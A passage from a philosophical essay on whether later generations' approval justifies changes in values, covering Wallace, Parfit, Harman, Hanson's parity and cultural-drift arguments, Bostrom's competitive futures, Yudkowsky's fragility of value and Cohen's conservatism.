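Wallace also thinks that approval of something tends to extend to the earlier events it depended on. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer on balance that it should have happened. Just as a person who intends an end must intend the necessary means, the mother who affirms her child's existence must also affirm the decision to conceive, without which the child would not exist. Wallace calls this the **affirmation dynamic**. He thinks it applies to the people we love and to the projects that give our lives meaning. It does not apply to everything people are glad of, since a parent can be glad that firefighters rescued the children and still wish there had been no fire.

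Once approval spreads from something to its causes, it is hard to see where it should stop. Someone who has built a life around academic philosophy needs universities that, in Wallace's view, would not exist in their present form without great inequality. No thoughtful person could endorse that inequality, yet what gives this person's life meaning depends on it. Wallace calls this the **bourgeois predicament**. Approval can also reach more distant events. If a child's ancestors met in a refugee camp, the parents' love for the child would commit them to affirming the war that filled the camp. Wallace accepts that such commitments make no sense, since nothing could make the war worth affirming, but he thinks that people who love their children have them anyway.

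Nagel finds this extravagant. He calls it "pathologically pessimistic" to doubt that a university like Wallace's own, in Berkeley, could exist in a just world. He also proposes a kind of statute of limitations, under which we take as given much of the world we did not create and affirm or regret only what came afterwards. In a further set of *Replies*, Wallace answers that any such limit would be arbitrary. This is a fair objection to choosing a cutoff date, but people who decline to ask whether the distant past should have happened don't need one.

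Two of Wallace's other critics, Jimmy Lenman and Karen Jones, suggest roughly that people can love and look after their children without taking a view on whether everything the children's existence depended on should have happened. Wallace admits that this attitude is coherent and that it sometimes tempts him, but he thinks people who loved this way would be less invested in those they love. This psychological claim is doubtful, because many devoted parents must have a war in their family history and no settled preference about whether it should have happened.

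A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it surprising how little Wallace defends the affirmation dynamic, given how much depends on it. The reviewer also points out that people who work to repair past injustice are trying to change the future, and can do so without wishing that the past had not happened. These objections count against the predicament but don't affect Wallace's reply to Williams. That reply requires only that approval sometimes extends back one step, from a child to the decision to have one, and that the decision can still have been wrong.

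### From a life to a civilisation

A technological change can also affect who exists. Derek Parfit pointed out in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984) that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have come from a different egg and sperm, and you would never have existed. Any large policy affects whom people meet and when they have children. After a century or two, Parfit thought, nobody in the community would be someone who would have been born under a different policy. He asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

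He used this to raise a puzzle about harm. Suppose a community uses up its resources, so that life is slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The later people still have lives worth living, and they would not exist if the community had conserved its resources, so the choice was not worse for any of them. *Persons in Prospect* gives a more everyday example, in which people in the twenty-second century walk to work and read by candlelight because we were wasteful, but would never have been born if we hadn't been. The **non-identity problem** is that most people still think the wasteful choice was bad, but they can't explain why by pointing to anyone it made worse off.

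Long after two historical paths diverge, they contain different individuals, rather than the same individuals with different values. Someone on one path who wishes that history had taken the other is wishing for a world without themselves or anyone they have ever met. This gives almost everyone whose life is worth living a reason to be glad of their own path. But people on other paths have the same reason to be glad of theirs, so it does not support any path over another.

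Parfit thought someone could be glad of a choice and still judge that another would have been better. If it was true in 1990 that it would be better if the girl waited, then it is still true in 2020 that it would have been better if she had. He thought he could accept this even if he were her child, because it would not mean that his existence was bad, or that he or his mother ought to regret it all things considered. Someone can likewise think the motor car was a mistake and be glad to have been born in a world that has it. Harman thinks many deaf adults overlook this distinction when they object to curing deafness in babies. They think it implies that they should wish they had not had the lives they did. But a person can value deaf people as they are and still choose differently for a child whom deafness has not yet shaped.

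People owe their existence to the past, but this probably explains little of their approval of it. Nagel mentions people who would not have been conceived if Hitler had not come to power. There must be many of them, yet hardly any speak well of the Second World War. They are glad to exist but can easily condemn the war because they still hold values by which it was terrible. Condemning a change is much harder when it has also removed the values by which people would have condemned it.

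The young mother is a poor model for that kind of change. She has gained a child, but her other values are much as they were, so she can still see what she lost by becoming a mother early. People who grow up with books don't usually feel attached to their world while believing that a world of memorised poetry would have been better. They see little to regret. They judge that the change was good, or at least did no great harm, so separating their gladness from their verdict will not correct that judgment.

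Even someone who accepts Harman's principle cannot apply it to such cases without first settling whose values to judge by. Under this principle, people should adopt a later preference only if they will not have become worse judges of value by then. When a whole society changes its values, people before the change may think that those after it are worse judges, and the later people will think that they themselves are better ones.

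The army recruit is a better model, but still a simpler case than a society. The recruit remembers being happily lazy and has friends who never enlisted and can point out what has changed. A society outlives the people who made the change, so after three or four generations nobody remembers the old way of life. If the change spread everywhere, no unchanged society is left for comparison.

There may also be nobody left with a complaint. In Nagel's account of Wallace's book, Gauguin's family still have a grievance against him, so Wallace thinks he should feel deeply torn however well he paints. The main moral objection to the young mother's decision was made on behalf of her child, but the child is glad to be alive, so nobody has a complaint that would give her reason to be torn.

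Technological changes often start like Gauguin's case and end more like the mother's. The textile workers who lost their jobs to machines had a grievance, and so did their families. Their distant descendants owe their existence to a history that includes those machines, and many have jobs that industry created. These descendants don't complain about the machines, but nobody ever answered the original complaint. The people who made it died, so the lack of complaints today doesn't show that the change was fair to those it hurt.

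In one way, though, it should be easier to be impartial about a civilisation than about a child. Wallace agrees that people can value Venice or Newton's science while having deeply mixed feelings about the history that produced them. Véronique Munoz-Dardé's example is the mezquita of Córdoba, the great mosque that became a cathedral, which visitors may admire while recoiling from the events behind it. On Wallace's account, only attachment creates pressure to affirm the past, and most people's attitude to the printing press is closer to admiring Venice than to loving a daughter. But someone who has spent forty years designing engines may find it harder to consider whether the world would be better without engines.

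The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses approval of one's own values, which is harder to put aside. Robin Hanson argues against too much control over later people's values by pointing out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not try to make ours more like theirs. Carlsmith replies that nearly anyone would be glad not to have been given different values. If we set in motion a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we had not steered them towards kindness, because they would judge kindness by their own values.

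Some people are exceptions, such as an unbeliever who wishes they had grown up with faith. But we are almost certain to be glad that the Greeks left our values alone, so our being glad is not evidence that they were right to. Carlsmith suggests asking first whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made our values more Greek. The answer to that question could easily be yes or no. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, in which case preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. If no fact or argument would have persuaded him, abolition would still be a loss by his values, even though we are pleased with it.

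### Approval as evidence

We should still take into account what people say about their own lives. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a mysterious box that many people have opened. They all report a marvellous experience unlike anything they had expected, and all seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Someone who has never opened the box has good reason to do so, even if they cannot imagine what is inside. The reports are good evidence because people would probably not make them, or seem to flourish, if the box were horrible. For a technological change, we therefore have to ask how likely people would be to approve of it if it had made things worse.

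Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change is equally likely to be for the better or for the worse. "Better" has to mean better by some standard other than the approval itself, such as a moral truth or the values people held before the change. Suppose also that people who grow up with a change approve of it with probability 0.95 if it was for the better and 0.90 if it was for the worse. Out of 200 such changes, we would expect the following.

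| | People approve | People disapprove | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes for the better | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Changes for the worse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All changes | 185 | 15 | 200 |
| Share that were for the better | 51% | 33% | 50% |

People approve of 185 changes, of which 95 were for the better, so learning that people approve of a change raises the probability that it was for the better from 50% to only about 51%. They disapprove of 15, of which 5 were for the better, so learning that they disapprove lowers the probability to 33%. We learn little from approval because we expected it either way. Disapproval is rare, but it is twice as likely after a bad change as after a good one. If we had started 80% confident that the change was for the better, approval would have raised this to 81% and disapproval would have lowered it to 67%.

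Approval from many people may be only slightly stronger evidence than approval from one, because their approvals are not independent. Each approval, taken alone, multiplies the odds that the change was for the better by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A hundred independent approvals would together raise the probability from 50% to more than 99%. But the same world formed all of these people, and if it could lead one of them to approve of a change for the worse, it could lead the others to do so too.

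The result depends on how much more likely people are to approve of good changes than bad ones. If they approved of 95% of good changes but only 50% of bad ones, their approval would raise the probability that a change was good from 50% to 66%. Nobody knows the real figures. To estimate them, a researcher would first have to decide which past changes were for the worse, and people shaped by different paths would disagree about that.

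We can still learn more by asking people why they approve, as Harman recommends for personal testimony. If a mother says her life is better with a child mainly because she would otherwise not have had this child, her report is weak evidence about how the two lives compare. It is better evidence if she has considered what she gained, what she gave up and what the other life would have been like. Suppose two people approve of motor cars. One says that her parents met in a traffic jam and that she can't imagine life without driving. The other has weighed the crashes, the dirty air and the streets where children no longer play against the journeys and the ambulances, and thinks that cars were worth it. The second opinion is better evidence. But the second person grew up in a world where few children play in the street, which may have affected how much that loss mattered to them. Asking for reasons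 therefore helps us discount approval that comes from attachment more than it helps us correct for changed values.

Disapproval of a technology is therefore especially informative when it comes from people who grew up with it. Suppose a survey found that most people who had used social media since childhood wished that nobody had invented it. They would have made friends through it and learned its jokes, and some would earn their living from it, all of which would incline them to approve of it. Their disapproval would therefore be harder to explain away than that of their grandparents, who might just miss what they were used to. With the numbers in the table, this finding would lower the probability that social media was a change for the better from 50% to 33%.

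Disapproval can mislead too. Someone who knows life before smartphones only from films may imagine it was better than it was, and complaining about phones may be a habit people pick up from one another. If people disapproved of 30% of good changes and 35% of bad ones, their disapproval would lower the probability that a change was good only from 50% to 46%. Harman also leaves open whether some aversions make it reasonable to regret a good choice, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad one. People who lived through a painful upheaval might have such an aversion to the technology that caused it, even if the technology was worth the pain.

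It also matters why the disappointed users disliked social media. They might say it ruined their concentration, as its early critics had feared. People who grew up with it would then agree with people who hadn't, and it would be hard to dismiss the critics' warning as an older generation's prejudice. But the users might instead complain that it showed them too few strangers' opinions of their appearance. The critics would not have considered that a fault, and might have seen the complaint as evidence that they were right.

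## The case for accepting whatever values come next

Later people's approval may be weak evidence that a change was for the better, but perhaps they don't owe us any evidence. We never asked our ancestors for permission to stop worshipping their gods, and our descendants may see no reason to ask for ours. People who defend accepting later values appeal to fairness between generations, to the greater knowledge later people will have, or to the fact that those values prevailed. These arguments are independent and don't combine well.

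### Parity with our ancestors

Our values differ greatly from our ancestors', and few of us consider that a disaster. Unless something sets our descendants apart from us, we shouldn't consider it a disaster if their values differ from ours. Robin Hanson has defended versions of this parity argument since at least 2010.

Ben Goertzel, whom Nesov attacked alongside Hanson, made a more modest claim. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he responded to the fear that an AI with roughly human values would soon diverge into something with no respect for human values. He argued that human value already takes several forms and is "fairly robust". This is a prediction that whatever comes next will still have a good deal in common with us, and it leaves open how we should judge the outcome if the prediction is wrong.

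Hanson expected something closer to the bad case. In his reply, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he called it inevitable that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who do things we dislike. He found this tolerable partly because he thought preventing it would take a world government, which seemed to him a worse risk.

Hanson's fullest statement of the argument is a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter on the dangers of advanced AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Hanson argued that their worries had little to do with machines. In his account, human power has grown faster and faster, and values change faster when power does. Since people live at least as long as they used to, each lifetime now contains more change, and the old increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.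 Parents have always responded by trying to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson called people who would hold back progress until they could fix their descendants' values "value totalitarians", although he conceded that their approach deserved consideration.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, brought a similar challenge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he summarises them, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can tell from how a mind was trained what it will want once it is powerful, and that very few of the things it might want would leave room for people or for joy. Hanson objects that culture and natural selection also shape minds, so the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who change, including entirely human ones. He also doubts the premises. He expects joy to be common among minds,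 thinks we can learn something from training about what a mind will later want, and sees no reason why all our influence should come at the start, since people could go on rewarding some behaviours and not others for a long time.

This is a good argument for consistency. A person who dreads a future run by machines because the machines' values will differ from ours, but is untroubled by great-great-grandchildren whose values will differ just as much, should explain the difference. But the person could become consistent either by no longer dreading the machines or by starting to dread the great-great-grandchildren, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

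Carlsmith argues that if human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants cared for nothing we could recognise as worthwhile, then anyone who wants the future to contain something of value has a reason to steer that drift more, not less. Carlsmith's test is whether the ancient Greeks would approve of our values on reflection. If they would, our history is a precedent only for changes that the earlier people would accept once they understood them. If they would still be horrified, and we are to our descendants as the Greeks are to us, we should expect our descendants' values to horrify us even on reflection, and it is hard to see why we should welcome that.

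Hanson leans towards thinking that ancient Greeks would be horrified by our values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations on the subject, and he has the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz say that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and approve of most of what we value. On this view, much ancient religion was a transaction, and a Greek who found that Apollo had nothing to offer would stop worshipping him. Hanson answers that many ancients would still be offended by such things as our disrespect for elders and family lineage, our self-indulgence and our preference for romance over family duty. He is probably right about some of these, since people did not honour their ancestors only to get something in return. But each difference he establishes makes parity less comforting, because it is one more way in which we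 should expect to be appalled by future values.

The size of the change matters too. Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, which suggests that values haven't moved very far since then from what he cares about. In another of the conversations, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that core values such as happiness have stayed the same while others changed. Hanson doubts this, and says that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubts that people know which of their values are the core ones. Someone might not mind if a favourite song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music, or even if music disappears as long as people enjoy something difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to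 preserve whatever you do value. That seems right, and being unsure which losses would matter is no reason to think that none would.

A critic can also argue that AI systems differ from descendants. A reply published with Hanson's 2012 comment points out that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child" would tell us nothing about how to treat it. Hanson answers that companies will build AIs to resemble us, because products that act as though they share our values sell better. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into a human economy will have human values.

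### Letting descendants choose

Parity looks stronger as a claim about what we are entitled to do. Even if our ancestors would have hated our values, perhaps they would have been wrong to prevent us from having them. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asks Grace why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose what we become. Parents raise their children to be like them but leave them some choices. If people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, they would have decided badly, because they had to build computers to learn what computers were good for.

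We already live with strangers whose values we don't share. Hanson said in a seminar, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, that we keep the peace through norms and laws rather than agreement about values. This is a good reason not to fear neighbours whose values differ from ours. It is less reassuring about the distant future, because the laws that protect you from robbery can't ensure that the year 3000 will contain anything you would care about. Norms and laws also keep the peace only while nobody is strong enough to ignore them.

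The appeal to choice also has a gap, because people can't choose the values they start with. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Leaving the boulder alone doesn't let Sally choose her values either. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and thinks others should take that discomfort seriously.

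I think the discomfort is easiest to justify once people exist. A generation that can read what it likes and disagree with its parents has choices that an older generation could take away. Respect for those choices is itself one of our present values, and someone who holds it strongly may accept descendants with very different tastes. They need not accept every possible descendant, though, and few such people would extend that respect to beings who want as much suffering as possible.

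### What later people will know

Another reason for accepting later values is humility. Our ancestors were confident in their views on slavery, witches and the place of women, and we think they were wrong. We are presumably wrong about something too, and our descendants will have centuries of evidence and argument that we lack. On this view, we should not overrule them, because they will know more than we do.

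The surgeon is a good authority because medicine, at its best, keeps treatments that work and drops those that don't. Whether later people are authorities on values depends on whether their values are selected in a similar way. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes weapons that work equally well for both sides from weapons that favour the side that is right. His example of the first kind in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) is violence, since being good doesn't make anyone better at fighting. His usual example of the second is reason. We have some grounds for accepting later values if they spread because people found the arguments for them convincing, but very little if they spread because the states that held them had more coal.

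Suppose an empire conquers its neighbours and teaches all their children to despise the weak. Two hundred years later, its citizens know far more chemistry than anyone alive at the conquest, and they still despise the weak. We should defer to them about chemistry, and listen if they report that pity had some harmful effect nobody had noticed. But they were taught their contempt rather than discovering that it was right, and they would have been taught it even if the conquered peoples had been right.

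Part of the argument holds even if values change entirely through competition. Most successful societies accumulate factual knowledge, whatever they value, because ignorance of disease or metallurgy puts a society at a disadvantage. We should therefore usually defer to later people when we disagree with them about facts, but when we disagree about values, humility gives us a reason to check our own reasoning, not to defer.

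It is harder to say how much past improvement came from learning. Most people count abolition as an improvement, but they judge it by their own values, and the history described earlier may reflect chance and economic fit as well as argument. Some competition may also support reasoning. Societies that permit open debate may grow richer because of it, and their citizens' values will have faced more criticism than those of a closed society. Surviving that criticism would be a reason to trust those values, but the society's wealth would not be a further reason.

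Hanson can't make much use of humility, because he says in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". The more arbitrary past change was, the less reason there is to defer to the people it produced. The parity argument doesn't require change to be driven by reason, but the more past change was, the weaker a precedent our history is for accepting changes that no reason supports.

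### Survival as proof

Someone could instead argue that winning makes values good, or at least shows that they are. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", came close to this view. In *Social Statics* (1851), he described progress as necessary, not accidental, and saw the suffering of the incapable and the idle as part of a severe but benevolent discipline. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct.

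Spencer, though, thought life was worth having only if it brought more pleasure than pain, so he didn't regard survival as good in itself. He expected evolution to produce people who enjoyed doing what social life required of them. His confidence in evolution therefore rested on a prediction that it would lead to happiness.

G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He pointed out that the fittest are only those most fit to survive, but people slide into thinking that the fittest are also the most fit for some good purpose. More generally, he argued that if "good" meant "more evolved", it would make no sense to ask whether something more evolved was good, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question does make sense, and sometimes the answer seems to be no. Moore called it the naturalistic fallacy to define goodness as a natural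 property of this kind.

Philosophers still dispute whether the general argument works, since someone who knew no chemistry could sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Moore's narrower point is safer. He also saw that Spencer might have meant only that evolution is a reliable sign of pleasure, and complained that Spencer never made this clear. Moore's argument about definitions doesn't apply to that claim, which depends on what evolution produces.

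The biologist T. H. Huxley had already given a reason for doubt in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). If the climate cooled enough, the fittest might be only lichens and microscopic organisms. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and it doesn't even have a single direction at any one time. Yudkowsky explains in *An Alien God* that it favours both foxes that catch rabbits and rabbits that escape foxes, because each population evolves separately and nothing directs the whole.

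Some recent writers have revived the appeal to success. The British philosopher Nick Land is associated with accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological and economic change. In *Hell-Baked* (2015), he wrote that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that ruthless selection made everything we admire. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by two writers using the names Beff Jezos and bayeslord, bases "effective accelerationism" on physics. It describes a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more energy, urges people to follow this "will of the universe", and declares no special allegiance to biological life.

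Land may be right about where our capacities came from, since friendship, curiosity and the love of music all have some evolutionary history. But selection won't necessarily keep any of them once something else works better. As for thermodynamics, if the universe tends towards energy use, it also tends towards burning out the stars, and nobody thinks we should speed that up. A physical tendency may help us predict what will happen, and it may be foolish to resist what nobody can stop, but neither point makes the result good.

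The investor Marc Andreessen also calls himself an accelerationist, but *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) mostly defends technology and markets on the grounds that they make people richer and freer, and he insists that they serve humanity. This argument rests on present values, and Andreessen would have to give it up if the machines stopped serving us. Writers who welcome the future whether or not it serves us need an argument that doesn't depend on present values.

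People can also seem to respect success when they are only submitting to power. In the Foresight Institute seminar, Hanson described government as a struggle in which some people win and the rest "submit and pretend that the winners were right all along". People have good reason to pretend the same about values that won.

### A future with nobody in it

Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), described how selection could go on rewarding success while removing everything we value. If people could run human minds as software, a mind that needed to do arithmetic might find a standard arithmetic program more efficient than its own faculties. Other programs would then become available for planning, negotiating and eventually most of what a mind does, and those who used them would outcompete those who didn't. At some point the most efficient arrangement may be collections of unconscious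 programs trading with one another, in an economy that could be immensely productive but contain nobody whose life went well or badly.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the beings may be conscious but do nothing but work. Humour, dancing, art and play take time and energy. They may have evolved partly because they were hard to fake, so people could use them to show off their health or intelligence to mates and allies. If employers could measure ability directly, joking and dancing would only use up time and energy. Bostrom argues that nothing in evolution rules out either future, though he doesn't say that either is likely. He also argues that avoiding them might require a power able to coordinate the whole world, which is the remedy Hanson fears.

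A small difference in growth rates can matter over a long time. Suppose two populations start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2% because it spends part of its effort on music. After 700 years, the musical population will be only about a thousandth of the total, but about a million times larger than when it started. Whether this is a disaster depends on whether there is room for both. Hanson makes a similar point in Lantz's account, telling Grace that both *Star Trek* fans and *Star Wars* fans can have more of what they want if minds spread into a larger space. That holds while there is space to spare, but once resources run short, a slower-growing population may lose what it has.

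Lovers of music could also wait, working as hard as anyone until the competition ended and playing music afterwards. But they would have to make sure that their successors still wanted to play, through a great many generations or redesigns. Competitors who didn't care what their successors wanted could skip this checking and experiment more freely. The more effort the checking takes, the more serious Bostrom's worry is.

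Hanson could reply that joy is probably common among minds that evolve, and he told Grace that he couldn't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour a mind devoted to paperclips. If so, Bostrom's futures are unlikely. But this reply would defend a competitive future by appealing to the joy it will contain. Somebody who judged futures only by survival would have to call the economy with nobody in it a success if it lasted.

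### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson has more recently become alarmed about how values are changing. *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car. A driver can stay on a winding road as long as the car isn't going too fast and the steering responds quickly enough. Similarly, he thinks, culture stays suited to its surroundings only if there are enough different cultures, and those that do badly disappear or copy others fast enough to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes within each culture.

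Three hundred years ago these conditions held. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change, and its population doubled about once every thousand years. War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Since then, Hanson argues, nation states have merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and those have largely merged into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

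The theory doesn't apply to technology and business, which still improve quickly because a firm can try a new accounting method by itself and go bankrupt if the method fails. Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily vary on their own, such as when to marry or how much schooling is respectable. He thinks these are becoming maladaptive, meaning that the groups that hold them will tend to shrink or lose influence. His main evidence is low fertility. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will slow to a stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, would then become dominant. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would pass eight billion in less than three centuries.

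The projection is fragile because it requires the Amish to stay Amish for fourteen doublings while everything around them changes. Low fertility is also less clearly a case of drift than Hanson suggests. Ideas now pass mostly between unrelated people, so an idea can spread very well even if the people who hold it have few children. That would be selection acting on ideas at the expense of families, rather than drift. The loss of variety is easier to accept, at least for elites, and it makes any shared mistake harder to notice.

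Hanson's complaint that this drift is maladaptive is compatible with his 2010 view that our descendants' values may acceptably differ from ours, because he can accept whatever values later people hold and still hope that there will be later people. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, which discusses one of his talks, raises the question of whose perspective makes the drift a problem. Hanson's answer is that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants should want those descendants to survive.

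But the answer gives people only a conditional reason. A Quaker who hopes for peaceful descendants has some reason to want a large family, but none to want descendants who flourish by taking up conquest. The same is true of anyone who wants more than just to have descendants. A person might also reasonably prefer a few excellent centuries to a very long future of the kind Bostrom describes.

The complaint would have a firmer basis if survival itself were what mattered. *disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* quotes Hanson describing a person who sees winning at natural selection as their core value, and everything about themselves that doesn't help them win as a random error. He presents this view as one extreme. Someone who adopted it would no longer accept whatever values came next, because they would reject the ones that lose.

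Hanson judges by ordinary human values as well as by survival. He notes in *Our Big Oops* that reviving poverty, war and disease might restore the pressure on cultures, but says the costs would be obviously severe. He also suggests that people are drifting back to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, less war and domination, and fewer children. Many readers will think much of this is an improvement, and calling it maladaptive doesn't show that they are wrong.

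Hanson's theory creates a difficulty for parity. If selection among many cultures kept our ancestors' values more or less sound, and that process has now broken down, then our descendants' values will come from a different and worse process, and the past is a poor precedent for accepting them. If Hanson were to answer that the breakdown began well over a century ago, so that our own values are already a product of it, he could no longer assume that our departure from our ancestors' values was no disaster.

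## Judging the future by the values people hold now

Someone who gives up the parity argument can instead adopt the present-values standard, which counts departures from the values people hold now as losses. Nesov's defence of this standard in *Value Deathism* depends on distinguishing what people can prevent from what they should welcome.

Readers of the post tested this with examples. One imagined a person whose deepest wish is to square the circle with Euclidean geometry, which is impossible. The reader thought that once the person learned this, they should stop trying and even stop wanting to. That may be right for a geometrical puzzle, but it seems wrong when a friend has an incurable illness. You might sensibly stop looking for a cure, but it would be strange to stop wishing for one. Another reader admitted that ruling the universe would be great but said they didn't even try. Nesov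 can agree, since people can rate an outcome highly and still have excellent reasons not to pursue it.

His claim about slow change also holds up. A flood might destroy every orchard in one valley overnight, while in the next valley each generation cuts down a few trees and plants none, until no orchards remain after two centuries. The slow loss is easier to live through and gives people many chances to change their minds. But anyone who cared whether the orchards would last loses the same thing in both valleys.

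Judging the future by the values people hold now assumes that they care about what happens after they die, and most do. As one reader pointed out, nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life on the condition that their family would be tortured a minute after their death. How far ahead people care is less clear. Another reader cared more about the near future and wanted to leave decisions about the distant future until it was closer. Someone whose concern for events falls by 1% with each year of distance will care less than 1% as much about what happens in 500 years as about what happens today. Value drift over that period would still be a loss by this person's values, but a small one. Nesov doubted that people know themselves well enough to be sure they discount the future like this.

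### How much a small change could cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning that even a small change in values could make the future almost worthless, though it kept nearly everything else people care about. If future minds had every human value except the dislike of repetition, they might replay a single excellent experience for ever. If they wanted to feel that they had made a discovery or helped a friend, but didn't care whether they really had, they might spend their lives in a pleasant dream. If they cared about everything except conscious experience, they might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

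Whether value is fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten things people value. If its overall worth is the average of the scores, losing one of the ten completely lowers a perfect total from 1 to 0.9. If its worth is the product of the scores, the same loss lowers the total to 0, and scoring 0.9 on all ten gives only about 0.35. Real values probably combine in both ways, since a future without music could still contain good lives, while one without consciousness could not.

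Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, reconstructs a more general argument for fragility. Someone who chooses fruit by its sweetness will do fairly well at a market, where the sweeter fruit is usually riper. With a laboratory and no other aim, the same person would end up with syrup. Two sets of values can likewise lead to the same choices in ordinary cases but to very different outcomes when somebody powerful pushes each to its limit. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might mean having everyone sing hymns in giant jewelled cubes.

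Katja Grace replies that Yudkowsky's examples involve particular kinds of small change. A face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but computer systems that learn to imitate faces almost never leave out the nose. Human values also rarely drift by losing one part and keeping the rest. More often people come to care somewhat less about one thing and somewhat more about another, as educated people did with memorised poetry. The argument about extremes also requires someone powerful enough to pursue a single aim that far, and nobody in history has been. Fragility is therefore a better reason to fear a single very powerful agent, such as the AIs that worry Yudkowsky, than to fear our grandchildren. Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, provided their values had grown out of human ones.

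### Keeping what already exists

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a separate reason to resist change. Although he firmly opposed the politics of the Conservative Party, he argued that people should be biased towards keeping a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something better. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's writings, a proposal that his college, All Souls, accept outside funding prompted him to set out this view.

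Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo carved it from a unique material and later realised he could reuse that material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. Destroying *David* to make *Eve* would increase the beauty in the world, but on Cohen's view it would treat *David* as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserves our loyalty. A large enough improvement can outweigh this bias towards what already exists, but even then people should lament what they have lost.

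A practice can be valuable in the same way. Although a world with books may contain more and better literature than a world of recited epics, Cohen could still hold that people had some reason to keep the recitations. Cohen's view goes beyond Nesov's argument, which takes people's values as they are. If people cared only about the total amount of beauty, Nesov's standard would let them destroy any statue to make a better one. Cohen thinks they would be mistaken about value.

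*Finding Oneself in the Other* (Bader, 2013), a review of the collection, describes in general terms a difficulty that Cohen's bias creates. Here is an example with invented numbers. An old practice is worth 10, a modest improvement on it would be worth 12, and a larger improvement would be worth 14. Whatever already exists gets 3 extra points.

| | Old practice | Modest improvement | Larger improvement |
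|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worth in itself | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Score while the old practice exists | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Score once the modest improvement has replaced it | 10 | 15 | 14 |

While the old practice exists, people should adopt the larger improvement and refuse the modest one. But if they adopt the modest one by mistake, its score rises to 15, and they should then keep it. Bader points out that the change would no longer look like a mistake. Before it, people who accept Cohen's view should dread swapping a 13 for a 12, but afterwards they can be pleased to have swapped a 13 for a 15. This is very close to ratification, because the new practice gains its extra points merely by coming into existence.

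Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, uses Cohen's own college to raise a related problem. Suppose All Souls takes the outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts birthday parties for small children and becomes a Christian rock label, and its fellows could reverse all this the next day. Cohen would surely want them to. But if the changed college still has some value, his principle gives them a reason to preserve it and none to restore the old one.

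Other versions of the view base the reason for preservation on people's attachments. Samuel Scheffler, whose account Nebel discusses, thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value, and Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, stresses that breaking an attachment is painful. These attachments explain why the fellows should restore their college while they still love it. They give much less protection over centuries, since the people who loved the old college die and their successors become attached to the record label. The present-values standard gives more protection over that time, because the values people held before the change remain the basis for judgment even after everyone who held them has died.

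### Whose values count as present

People alive today disagree about a great deal, so their values may not lead to a single verdict. In the table of ratings for outcomes A, B and C, people with present values gave B a 7 and C a 6, but those could be averages. If half of them gave B a 9 and C a 4, and the other half gave B a 5 and C an 8, then half would think C much better than B, and nobody would have given either outcome its average rating.

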